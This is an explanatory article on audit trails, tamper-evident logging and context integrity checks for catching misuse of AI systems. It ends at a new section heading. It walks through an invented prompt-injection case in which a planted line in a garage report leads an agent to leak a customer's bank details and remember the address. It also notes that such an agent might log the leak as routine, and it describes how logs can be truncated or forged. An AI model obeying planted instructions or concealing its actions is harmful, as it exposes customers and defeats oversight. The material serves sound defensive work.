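# Audit trails and context integrity checks for detecting misuse of AI systems

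## What do audit trails and context integrity checks do, and whose misuse could they reveal?

An audit trail for an AI system is a set of linked records from which a reviewer can reconstruct who used the system, what they did, when, and on whose authority. A context integrity check tests whether a piece of text given to an AI model came from its stated source and has stayed the same since. Both come from older practices in computer security. Organisations use them to debug systems, comply with the law, and find misuse, which is the use of an AI system by a person or organisation for a purpose that the law or the supplier's rules forbid.

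Misuse of a language model is easy to miss because it mostly consists of ordinary sentences. Microsoft (2026) warns in its guidance on "prompt abuse" that small differences in phrasing can manipulate a system and leave no obvious trace, and that attempts to access sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logs.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use the term "audit trail" more broadly. Their trail covers a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and links technical events to the approvals behind them. The records of daily use matter most for catching a customer who wants help with a fraud, while the approvals become important when the suspect works inside the organisation. Contextual integrity, the subject of Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, is an idea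 from privacy theory about which information is appropriate to share in a given task. It is separate from context integrity checks, despite the similar name.

### The path of a request

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks the company's AI assistant whether a customer's policy covers a garage's repair bill. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that builds a model into a product or uses it in its own work. A separate company, the provider, runs the model and answers requests sent to it.

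The handler signs in and types the question. The insurer's application then assembles the context, which is all the text and data the model will receive for one response. It starts with a system prompt (standing instructions, such as to discuss only claims) and adds the question and the text of the policy. The application sends the context to the provider through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, along with a key that identifies the insurer's account. The provider's servers check the key, run the model and return its output. That output may be a tool call, such as a request to look up the bill in the insurer's payments system. The model produces only the name of the tool and the details to look up. The insurer's software runs the lookup and sends the result to the provider in a second request, from which the model produces its answer.

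That second request normally repeats everything in the first. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes an interface that by default does not keep a conversation between calls, so the caller sends the full history each time. Callers may also write the earlier "assistant" messages, which represent the model's replies. Developers have legitimate reasons to do this, such as giving the model a sample exchange to follow. But a caller can also invent a conversation in which the model appears to have already agreed to help. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation between calls. However, a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and the servers delete it within an hour of its last use, so an investigator could not retrieve it from them the next day.

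At each stop on this path someone can make a record, and at each stop someone can change the context.

| Stop | What a record there could contain | How the context could change there |
|---|---|---|
| The handler's device | The typed question, the time, details of the device | Malicious software rewrites the question before it leaves |
| The insurer's application | The login, the question, the system prompt in force, the documents fetched, the tool calls | A member of staff or an intruder edits the system prompt, the history or a document |
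| The provider | The insurer's key, the whole context as it arrived, the model version, the output | The provider adds instructions of its own |
| The payments system or document store | Which account asked, and what the system returned | Someone plants text in a stored file or falsifies an entry |

The insurer and the provider can each keep a copy of the context as it passed between them, and a mismatch between the copies is evidence that something changed. Bringing such records together is harder than the table suggests. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank that must investigate bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. In many current deployments, they write, the prompt settings and approvals the bank would need are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. No single organisation controls the model's whole life cycle, so a usable trail has to work with partial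 information from several organisations.

### Why a model cannot tell who wrote its context

A context usually has labelled parts. In an early version of its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2024) distinguished messages from the platform (OpenAI itself), the developer, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tools. The application sets these labels, not the model, and it can mislabel where text came from. If the insurer's software labels a stranger's email "user", the model receives it as the user's words.

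Providers train their models to give different weight to different parts of the context. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, "operators" (mostly deployers) and users. The model should treat documents, search results and tool outputs as information and not obey commands it finds inside them. It should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. These rules are meant to help the model act sensibly under uncertainty, but they don't remove the uncertainty. The constitution acknowledges that Claude "typically can't verify who it is speaking with".

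The difficulty lies in how the models work. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares them with databases. A database engine can keep commands and stored data strictly apart, so that a customer's surname never runs as an instruction. A language model treats all its input the same way, using the text so far to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Labelling the source of a passage helps less than one might expect, since *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source largely from how the passage sounds.

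A model asked whether a message is genuine can only make another prediction from the same suspect text. A context integrity check therefore has to run in ordinary software outside the model, where facts about a document's origin are still available, such as which connection delivered it, which key came with it, and what its fingerprint was when the insurer filed it.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

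People often say that a record or document is "verified" without saying in what respect. The garage's bill helps to pull the possibilities apart.

The bill has integrity if the text that reached the model is the text the sender sent. It has authenticity if the sender really was the garage. A forged bill that reaches the model unaltered has integrity but not authenticity. Completeness means that nothing is missing. If the garage also sent a second page refunding half the sum, a model that received only the first page would have a genuine, unaltered but badly misleading document. Attribution ties an action to a real person, here the handler whose login accompanied the question. Truth, which here means whether the car needed the repair, is the hardest of the five for software to check.

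Technical tools are best at verifying integrity. A context check can compare a document with a fingerprint taken earlier, and a log can use hash chains, which make later edits detectable. These tools can also verify authenticity if the source holds a secret key or uses a channel that nobody else can use, as with signed prompts. A key check shows only that someone with the key sent the text, so a thief who has copied the key would also pass.

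It is harder to verify that a log is complete. A well-built log can reveal that someone has removed an entry, but an event that no one recorded leaves no gap. Context has the same weakness. The caller resends the conversation with each request, so it can leave out the turn in which the model refused, and the new request may show no sign of the omission. A provider that had kept the earlier request could check for this by comparing the two.

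An audit log can trace an action to an account, but cannot by itself show who was using it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and so as "the unit of accountability". Its glossary has a separate entry for a principal that several individuals share. Because an audit log records principals, identifying a person takes other evidence, such as a payment, a device, a door pass or a confession. An investigator who skips this step may accuse the wrong person even if the log is accurate.

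Neither audit trails nor context integrity checks can establish whether a user is telling the truth. This matters for detecting misuse because many requests are acceptable or not depending on a purpose that only the user knows. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. They think the model should help, although it cannot verify the claim, if the deployer has given no relevant instructions and nothing makes the claim implausible. If the user lied, even a perfect audit trail would show only what the user said and when. Records of the model's reasoning have a similar limit. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, treats stated reasoning as another model output and advises investigators to reconstruct inputs, outputs and actions, "not hidden intent".

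### Four kinds of misuser, and who holds the records

A paying user who breaks the rules under their own name is the easiest to trace. If they use the provider's own app, the provider has their account, their payment details and, for as long as it retains them, their conversations. If they use a deployer's product, the deployer can tell which customer typed the request, but the provider may have only the deployer's key and text from thousands of users. A provider that spots a worrying request then needs the deployer's help to find out who sent it, unless the deployer passes along an identifier for each user.

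A thief who takes over someone's account produces the same records, but under the victim's name. The prompts may look out of character, but the sign-in history is likely to be better evidence. It could show an unfamiliar device, a new country, or a session that began while the owner was asleep. Whoever runs the login system holds that history, and this may be neither the deployer nor the provider. The victim can also identify requests they did not make. If a thief steals an API key, the deployer's application may show nothing, because the thief calls the provider directly. Investigators can instead check the provider's log and the deployer's next invoice.

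An insider has more ways to do harm. An employee of the insurer could edit the system prompt so that the assistant approves a friend's claims without scrutiny. The insurer's change history and approval records could help reveal this, as could the provider's copy of the prompt it received. An employee of the provider could read customers' conversations or alter the instructions that the provider adds. Only the provider holds the relevant access records, and the insurer would notice, at most, that the answers had changed. At either company, the records are of little use if the suspect can edit them. OWASP recommends keeping the records of an AI agent's actions in tamper-evident storage that the agent cannot modify, and the same reasoning applies to a system administrator.

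The fourth misuser is the organisation that runs the system, which also holds the records that could reveal its misuse. If it rents a model from a provider, the provider has a second set of records, but if it runs a model on its own machines, no one else need have any. OpenAI, for example, has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The most direct evidence of whether it keeps this promise is the system messages themselves, which OpenAI holds. Members of the public have only their own questions and the answers they received. There are also fewer standards for judging misuse by a provider, because it writes its own rules and can change them. The remaining standards are the law and the company's public or contractual commitments.

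### Detection and prevention

Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* separates three jobs that a secure system has to do. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that party's request is allowed. Auditing records those decisions so that someone can later work out what happened and why. Unlike the other two, auditing by itself cannot stop an act beforehand. A context integrity check can block an altered document if the application runs it before passing the document to the model. If an investigator runs the check later on stored copies, it can only reveal the alteration.

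Why bother with detection, then, if the harm has already happened? Lampson's answer is that ordinary life depends on it. House locks are poor, and what keeps burglary down is that burglars are at some risk of arrest. On his account a wrongdoer weighs the gain against the cost of punishment times the probability of suffering it. In symbols, misuse stops being attractive when

*p × C > G*

where *G* is the gain, *C* the cost of the punishment and *p* its probability. For misuse of an AI system, *p* is itself a product: a record must exist, someone must notice it, and the evidence must lead to a person whom somebody can punish. With invented figures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for these steps, *p* is 0.18. Perfecting the records would raise it only to 0.20, whereas doubling the chance that someone notices would raise it to 0.36. Tamper-evident logs are valuable, but on their own they do little to deter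 anyone who expects that nobody will read them.

The size of *C* is also a problem. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company investigates misuse of Claude, describes banning the accounts involved, identifying the people behind them "where the evidence allows", and sometimes passing findings to governments. A ban is a heavy penalty for a business that has built its product on the model, but only a nuisance for someone who can open another account in ten minutes.

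Detection can limit harm even when it fails to deter an attacker. An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, as David C points out, so failed tool calls can reveal the attempt early. Anthropic uses what its investigators learn to improve its classifiers and safeguards, which makes later attempts harder for other people too. Detection can also prevent harm if it is fast enough, because software that recognises an attack with sufficient confidence can halt the response before the user receives it. OWASP notes that an overly sensitive system also halts legitimate work.

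All of this assumes that someone can reach the wrongdoer and that the victims can bear the loss. Lampson makes an exception for national security, where avoiding mistakes matters more because the stakes are higher and no police or courts are available to punish the attacker. The same exception covers a foreign intelligence service using a model through false accounts, and anyone whose first success would do irreparable damage. Against such attackers, an audit trail mainly helps defenders learn what happened, and they have to rely mostly on prevention.

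## What has to be recorded for misuse to be visible?

An audit trail can help defenders only if someone recorded the right information at the time. Developers design most software logs to find faults, so a log may show only that a request took 1.8 seconds and ended without an error, even if that request leaked a customer's bank details.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identity and credential | Which account made the request, and with which login or key? |
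| Time | When did it happen, and what came before and after? |
| Model version | Which model produced the output? |
| Hash of the system prompt | Which standing instructions were in force? |
| Prompt and response | What did the user ask for, and what came back? |
| Retrieved documents | What else did the model read, and in which version? |
| Tool calls with parameters | What did the system do, and to whom? |
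| Memory writes | What did the system store that will enter later contexts? |
| Classifier results | Did automatic screening run, and did it flag anything? |
| Approvals | Who allowed the action, and what could they see when they did? |
| Linking identifiers | Which event led to which? |

System prompts are long and accompany every request, so storing each version once and putting only its hash in each record saves space. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Each record needs separate entries for the account and the key because one account can have several keys. If a thief copies one key, an investigator can then separate the thief's requests from most of the owner's.

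Deployed products record some of the items on this list. According to Microsoft, the audit records for Copilot, the assistant in its office software, show who used it, when and where, and identify the files and other resources it drew on. The text of the conversation is stored elsewhere. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft tool attempts to retrieve the chat text and link it to the logged event.

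### An agent that reads a file and sends a message

Suppose the insurer's assistant can now act as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of tool calls. A claims handler asks it to read a garage's report and reply to the garage. A week later the customer complains that a stranger has their bank details. The insurer's records, invented and abbreviated here, look like this.

| No. | Time | Who | Event | Details | Prompted by |
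|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Handler 204, office login | Request | "Read the garage's report on claim 7731 and reply to them"; system prompt hash 4c1e | – |
| 2 | 10:02:13 | Assistant, for handler 204 | Tool call: read file | Report on claim 7731, file hash 9ab0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Screening classifier | Result | No suspicious instructions found in the file | 2 |
| 4 | 10:02:19 | Assistant, for handler 204 | Model output | Model version 3.1; a draft with the customer's bank details, to an unfamiliar address | 2 |
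| 5 | 10:02:41 | Handler 204 | Approval | The screen showed the garage's name but not the address | 4 |
| 6 | 10:02:42 | Assistant, for handler 204 | Tool call: send message | Address and full text | 5 |
| 7 | 10:02:44 | Assistant, for handler 204 | Memory write | "Use this address for this garage in future" | 6 |

The investigator opens the saved version of the report, checks that its hash is 9ab0, and finds an instruction near the end for whoever handles the claim to send the bank details to that address. Someone planted this instruction in text that the model would read, which is called prompt injection. The handler made an innocent request and approved the reply on a poorly designed screen, so the main suspect is whoever wrote the instruction.

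That conclusion depends on several recorded details. Without the handler's account, the request could have come from anyone in the department. If the account is recorded but the credential is not, a stolen key looks the same as the office login. Without the times, nobody can compare the request with the handler's shifts or sign-in history.

Investigators need the prompt to tell an innocent handler from a guilty one, because the record of the sent message would be identical if the handler had typed the strange address into the request. The file's hash matters as much. Without it, a guilty handler could add the planted line to the report the next day and blame the garage, and nobody could show that the assistant had read a version without that line.

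Other gaps in the records would leave other explanations possible. Without the system prompt's hash, the investigator could not rule out that a colleague changed the standing instructions that morning and restored them by lunch. Without the model's output, they could not rule out that someone added the bank details after the model wrote its draft. And without the model version, they would not know which model to rerun to test whether it follows the planted line.

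A tool call without its parameters shows that a message left, but not where it went or what was in it. Without the classifier's result, the insurer cannot tell whether its screening failed or never ran, which need different fixes. Without the approval, it looks as though no person had a chance to stop the message. Without the memory write, the insurer might close the case while the assistant keeps sending replies to the same address. Without the links between records, the insurer has only their times to go by, which may be enough for seven records but will not show which file led to which message if forty handlers are using the assistant at once.

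Even the full set of records does not prove why the model wrote what it did, because the handler's request and the planted line were both in its context. Ojewale and colleagues accept that audit trails in general can be used to verify the order of events, but that causation is a matter of judgement. Rerunning the same model without the planted line would give better evidence of the cause.

### Two proposed formats

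In the framework that Ojewale and colleagues propose, every event record contains a number, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and space for details. Two hashes link each record to the previous one. The same log includes approvals and waivers of normal controls, along with who made each decision, their reasons and any conditions. An auditor can therefore check whether a new prompt template went live before or after somebody approved it.

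Ojewale and colleagues' prototype is a small Python library. One part attaches to training software, and another prompts managers to enter their approvals. A third sits between users and the model and records hashes of each request and response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview of the text. In the claims case, the trail could show who had approved the assistant, but with previews off nobody could read what the handler had asked. The prototype shows that developers can add such a trail with few changes to their code, but it did not test whether the trail helps anyone catch a misuser. They suggest field experiments on whether the availability of an audit changes behaviour, and the argument that audit trails deter misuse depends on the results.

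*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard, and its current version expires in February 2027.

The draft has twelve mandatory fields:

- the record's number and time
- the agent's identifier and software version
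- the session number
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- a "trust level" for how firmly others have verified the agent's identity
- the number and hash of the previous record
- the phase, meaning whether the recording software wrote the entry before, during or after the action

The model's identifier, hashes of the input and output, and a signature are optional. The most serious omission for catching misuse is that no mandatory field identifies the person who gave the agent its task. Among the optional fields, only the note of a human override identifies a person. Memory writes also have no category of their own, although a deployer could log them as tool calls.

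The phase field improves on ordinary logs. An approval recorded before the message leaves is evidence that a control was operating, whereas software could have added a later one just to make the file look complete. Sharif therefore requires refusals to be recorded before execution. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the same rule applies to permission to move money, delegate a task or change anything outside the agent. A dishonest recorder could still mislabel the phase, but an outside timestamping service offers some protection because its time can be compared with the mail server's.

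### Where to make the record

The provider has the best view of what the model received and produced. But it may be able to identify the caller only by the insurer's key, and it cannot see the click on the approval screen or whether the insurer's software carried out a tool call the model requested.

The insurer's application can link most of the events, but anyone able to alter the application may also be able to alter what it records. The log of a tool such as the mail server provides the best evidence that an action took place. However, many applications connect to their tools through one shared account, in which case the mail server's log would show "claims assistant" for every handler.

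Operating system records matter most for agents that can write and run their own programs. Such an agent can read a file or send data with a short script, without calling a dedicated tool such as "read file". The operating system can record the program, the file and the network connection. But these records don't identify claims or approvals, and they contain traffic to the provider only in encrypted form.

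These views are most useful in combination. If the mail server sent a message that the application has no record of, the investigator has found either a fault or a route around the controls. To make this comparison possible, the application has to pass a task identifier to each tool, and the tool has to keep it.

An agent can also write its own log, but that is weaker evidence. Sharif points out that the agent could omit or alter records without anyone outside detecting it. A planted instruction that makes an agent leak data can also make it log the step as routine, so this can happen without ill intent on the agent's part. The draft allows agents to keep their own records at the two lowest trust levels. At higher levels, it recommends that a separate component keep them, such as a gateway through which the agent's traffic must pass. The insurer will often run the gateway as well, and a dishonest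 administrator there may have a strong incentive to tamper with the records, so Sharif is too generous in writing that this component has "no incentive to omit or alter records".

If an assistant's log is the only record that a user read a file, an error in that log can hide the access from reviewers. In July 2025, Zack Korman, a technology executive at the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file and returned its contents without the access appearing in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a read through Copilot normally appears as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user. In the faulty cases, the reference to the file was missing, so no entry connected the user to the document. An employee could exploit this deliberately, but it also happened by accident,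 as it did when Korman was trying to generate log entries for a product test.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers on 17 August 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It rated the flaw "important", issued no public vulnerability number, and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already demonstrated the flaw at a security conference in August 2024. Organisations may therefore have relied on incomplete logs for at least a year. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes no direct harm, but this is weak reassurance because the flaw removed the evidence that would have revealed any harm.

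A second gap concerned the people who manage agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test in which staff at the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, changed its settings and compared the log with Microsoft's list of recorded events. Four kinds of event were missing, including changes to an agent's login requirement and to its conversation logging. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off the record of their conversations without either change appearing in the log. Microsoft had fixed all four by October 2025, but in later tests the changes to login and conversation logging appeared only occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Any deployer can run the same kind of test to find missing events, which inspecting existing entries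 would not reveal.

### Full text or only hashes

A log that holds every prompt and document in readable form creates a second store of customers' confidential information. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access rules. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records, so deployers who need the text for debugging must keep it in a separate system.

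A hash can show whether two texts are the same. If the stranger hands over the message they received, the investigator can compute its hash and compare it with the hash of what the assistant sent, but this works only if somebody still has the message. An investigator cannot read a hash or search a million of them for bank details. Hashes also would not show that fifty accounts had sent nearly the same request, because changing one comma produces an entirely different hash. If only the hashes of old requests survive, investigators could not run a better classifier on those requests next year.

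Hashing alone also doesn't protect data that has few possible values. A six-digit claim number has only a million, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all within seconds and find the match. Sharif's statement that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data holds for long, unpredictable text, but not for numbers like these. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this, but the deployer must then store that value safely and produce it whenever an investigator needs to check a match.

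### Who gave the order in a chain of agents

Suppose the insurer's planning agent asks a document agent for a summary and then tells a payments agent to act on it. The payment record will name the payments agent, although the mistake or malicious order may have come from earlier in the chain. Sharif's format has a "delegation" record for such handoffs, which contains the receiving agent's identifier and a hash of the task.

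*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for working out which agents were responsible for a harmful outcome. Every message between agents records its author, its content, the earlier messages the author is acting on, and the effect the author intends. The author signs each message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Citing an earlier message counts as an admission that the author acted because of it. The audit software sets aside messages that fail a check and notes any cited messages that are missing.

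To assign responsibility, the software first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that would have had to be different for the harm not to occur, and reruns the incident with that change to confirm it. Each message in the set receives the grade

*ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)*

where *|X|* is the number of messages in the set and *|W|* is the number of other messages that the analysis has to hold fixed. Suppose two agents each order the same wrongful payment, and either order would have been enough. Stopping one changes nothing, so *X* contains both orders, *W* is empty, and each agent gets a grade of 1/2. Fault is a separate question. An agent is culpable only if it also broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance, so a mail tool that faithfully sends what it receives can be a cause of a leak without being to blame.

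Du and Chen tested this on a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, with some faults introduced deliberately. In 138 of 145 failures, an agent that made an error shared responsibility with the agent that was supposed to combine the answers correctly. A method that blames only one agent will get such cases partly wrong. A language model that read the log and blamed one agent had an average error of 0.589, measured as the total distance between the reported and true grades. Audita's error was 0.170 with access to the correct answers and 0.159 without it.

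The comparison favors Audita somewhat, because the "true" grades follow the same duty-based definition that Audita computes. An existing method that averages each agent's contribution across combinations of agents came much closer, at 0.223, and did better than Audita on the smallest model. On 184 older logs that could not be rerun, a stripped-down version of Audita picked the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, against 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges. Much of Audita's advantage therefore seems to come from better records and the ability to replay them.

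The tests with hostile agents are more relevant to misuse. Forged messages did not affect the verdict when the record was signed. When Du and Chen removed the signatures and seals, the same forgeries made the audit blame an innocent agent in all 450 trials. Deleting messages made the verdict less precise, but the software flagged every deletion. In another 600 incidents, an insider with a valid key manipulated events so that an innocent agent actually became a cause of the harm. The audit identified the insider every time and never found the innocent agent at fault.

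These results depend on conditions that a real misuser may break. If a thief signs with a stolen key, the record points to the key's owner. Agents can also coordinate outside the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination there, 15.7% of the responsibility became invisible, although the audit did not shift it onto anyone else. Exact replay needs a fixed copy of the model, so a customer renting a model from a provider would get only statistical evidence. Changing the list of duties while keeping the facts the same reversed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases. All the evidence so far comes from simulations.

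### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers some sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products. The insurer's car-repair assistant and many of the general-purpose chatbots that people misuse probably fall outside it. Under the main rule, the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation.

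The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record for other systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and human oversight. The handler's approval screen is a failure of this kind.

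Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same minimum under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance notes. Six months is short when problems take a long time to discover. The Copilot flaw was completely repaired a year after it was first publicly demonstrated, and by then an organisation that deleted its logs after six months could not have re-examined the first half of that year. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems.

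None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Sharif's draft, published a month after the amendment, still gives the start date as August 2026. High-risk systems on the market by the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

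## How can a log reveal that someone has altered or shortened it?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs but, as Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), it does not prescribe cryptographic protection for them. An ordinary log is a file or a database table. If an administrator at the insurer were working with whoever received the bank details, they could replace the strange address with the garage's real one throughout the log. All seven records would then show the investigator an innocent reply.

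Software cannot stop a person who controls a machine from erasing what is on it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) states that preventing deletion requires write-only hardware, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The aim of cryptography here is only to make a log tamper-evident, so that an auditor can detect changes afterwards.

### A chain of hashes

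The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The logging software computes a hash for each record from the record's contents and the hash before it:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)*

Here *rᵢ* is record number *i* and *H* is the hash function. The first record uses a fixed starting value, usually a row of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point. Sharif's format for agent logs includes this kind of chain. The table shows three records before and after someone edits record 2. Its four-character hashes are invented, and a real hash is usually 64 characters long.

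| No. | Record | Hash when written | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handler 204 asks for a reply to the garage | 71c0 | 71c0 |
| 2 | Assistant sends the message to ~~a strange address~~ the garage | e93a | 4f18 |
| 3 | Assistant saves the address | 05bd | b6e2 |

An auditor who recomputes the hashes gets 4f18 for record 2, where the log has e93a. If the editor also replaced e93a with 4f18, the mismatch moves to record 3, whose hash was computed from e93a. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 also breaks the chain.

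But the editor can then replace 05bd with b6e2. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole store can recompute every hash from the edit to the end, and the result will pass the auditor's check. The last record has even less protection because nothing follows it. Someone can delete record 3 without recomputing anything, and the first two records still form a valid chain.

A hash chain on its own reveals accidental changes and careless edits. Detecting changes by a competent editor requires either a secret that the editor does not have or a copy of a hash that the editor cannot reach.

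### Keys that the machine destroys

A message authentication code is a tag computed from a message and a secret key, and only someone with the key can produce a valid one. Tagging each record would reveal edits to it by anyone who lacks the key. But the logging machine needs the key to compute the tags, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too.

Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by changing the key after every record. The logging machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. After tagging the hash of record *i* with key *Aᵢ*, the logging machine computes the next key and irretrievably erases the old one:

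*Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)*

Nobody can feasibly reverse a good hash function, so someone who has one key can compute all the later keys but none of the earlier ones. The trusted machine has the starting key, so it can check every tag. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the property that such logs need, which is that a stolen key should not help anyone forge records made before the theft.

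Suppose an intruder takes over the insurer's logging machine just after record 500. The machine then holds key 501, so the intruder can write whatever they like from then on, and no scheme of this kind can prevent it. But they cannot produce a valid tag for an altered record 480, because key 480 no longer exists on the machine. Record 500 is at risk only if the intruder arrives before the machine erases key 500.

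Shortening the log is harder to detect. Suppose the intruder deletes records 481 to 500, which show the break-in. The remaining 480 are genuine and have valid tags. If logging then resumes, the next record needs key 481, which the intruder does not have, so the trusted machine will find the break. The intruder can't close the log at record 480 either, because Schneier and Kelsey require a closing record, which also needs key 481. But while the log stays open, the shortened version looks the same as a log in which nothing happened after record 480. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. The trusted machine can detect it only if it has an expected record count, which it usually lacks because most systems write records when something happens, not on a schedule.

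They also found a weakness in how a reviewer checks a log that is still open. The reviewer sends the trusted machine only the last hash and its tag, since the last hash is meant to cover everything before it. An intruder with the current key can alter record 480, recompute the chain, and put a valid tag on a new last record, so the log passes. The old tags from record 480 onwards no longer match, but nobody will notice until the trusted machine checks them one by one.

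Ma and Tsudik's remedy is a single running tag for the whole log. The software combines each new record's tag with the running one, then erases the separate tag. An intruder who wanted to pass off a log ending at record 480 as complete would need the running tag from that point, which the software has since overwritten. The disadvantage is that checking one record requires checking all of them. The logging tool described in ManKier's *secure-logging* manual page takes a similar approach, changing its key with every entry and keeping a code for the complete archive in a separate file.

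All these schemes depend on erasing every copy of old keys and tags. An intruder who finds last night's backup could restore a valid log that ends last night, and if the backup includes the key in use at that time, they could forge everything written since. Erasing a key from a running program can also be difficult. The documentation of waxseal, an open-source logging library for AI agents, warns that Python programs cannot reliably wipe a key from memory.

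A shared secret also limits who can usefully check the log, because anyone who holds the starting key can forge the log from the beginning. That may be tolerable within one company, but such a log would not settle a dispute between the insurer and its provider. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from verifying it, so an outsider can check the records without being able to create them.

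Schneier and Kelsey were writing about machines that are only occasionally in contact with a trusted one, such as electronic wallets. They acknowledge that a machine with a constant, reliable connection can send each record to the trusted machine as it is written. An insurer's servers normally have such a connection. Sending records away makes intruders much less of a problem, but the log's integrity then depends entirely on whoever runs the receiving machine.

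### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the log's owner may cheat from the first day, so outside auditors check the owner by demanding proofs. With a hash chain, these proofs are large because the auditor has to go through every record between two points. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is present could take 800 MB with a chain, while their own design needs 3 KB.

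The design is based on a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any record therefore changes the root.

To prove that record 3 is in a four-record log, the owner supplies record 3, the hash of record 4, and the hash that covers records 1 and 2. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash of record 4, combines that with the remaining hash, and compares the outcome with the root they already hold. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and every extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for a million records, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 640 bytes, plus the record itself. The insurer could prove that its log contains one handler's request without revealing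 what the other handlers asked.

An inclusion proof applies to only one root, and the root changes whenever the log grows. A dishonest owner could drop an old record and publish a new root for the remaining records. To rule this out, the auditor asks for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with the entire old log.

In Crosby and Wallach's example, an auditor has the root from when the log held three records and now receives the root for seven. The log's owner sends five hashes: one that covers records 1 and 2, one each for records 3 and 4, one that covers records 5 and 6, and one for record 7. The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match the roots the auditor received, the first three records are unchanged, and the auditor can confirm this without reading them.

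Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in this way (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list). The method is also fast enough for busy systems. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

However, the proofs reveal tampering only if somebody asks for them. An owner who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper undetected with the records it covers. Crosby and Wallach therefore require some auditor to examine every root, and they assume at least one auditor is incorruptible.

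### One log, two histories

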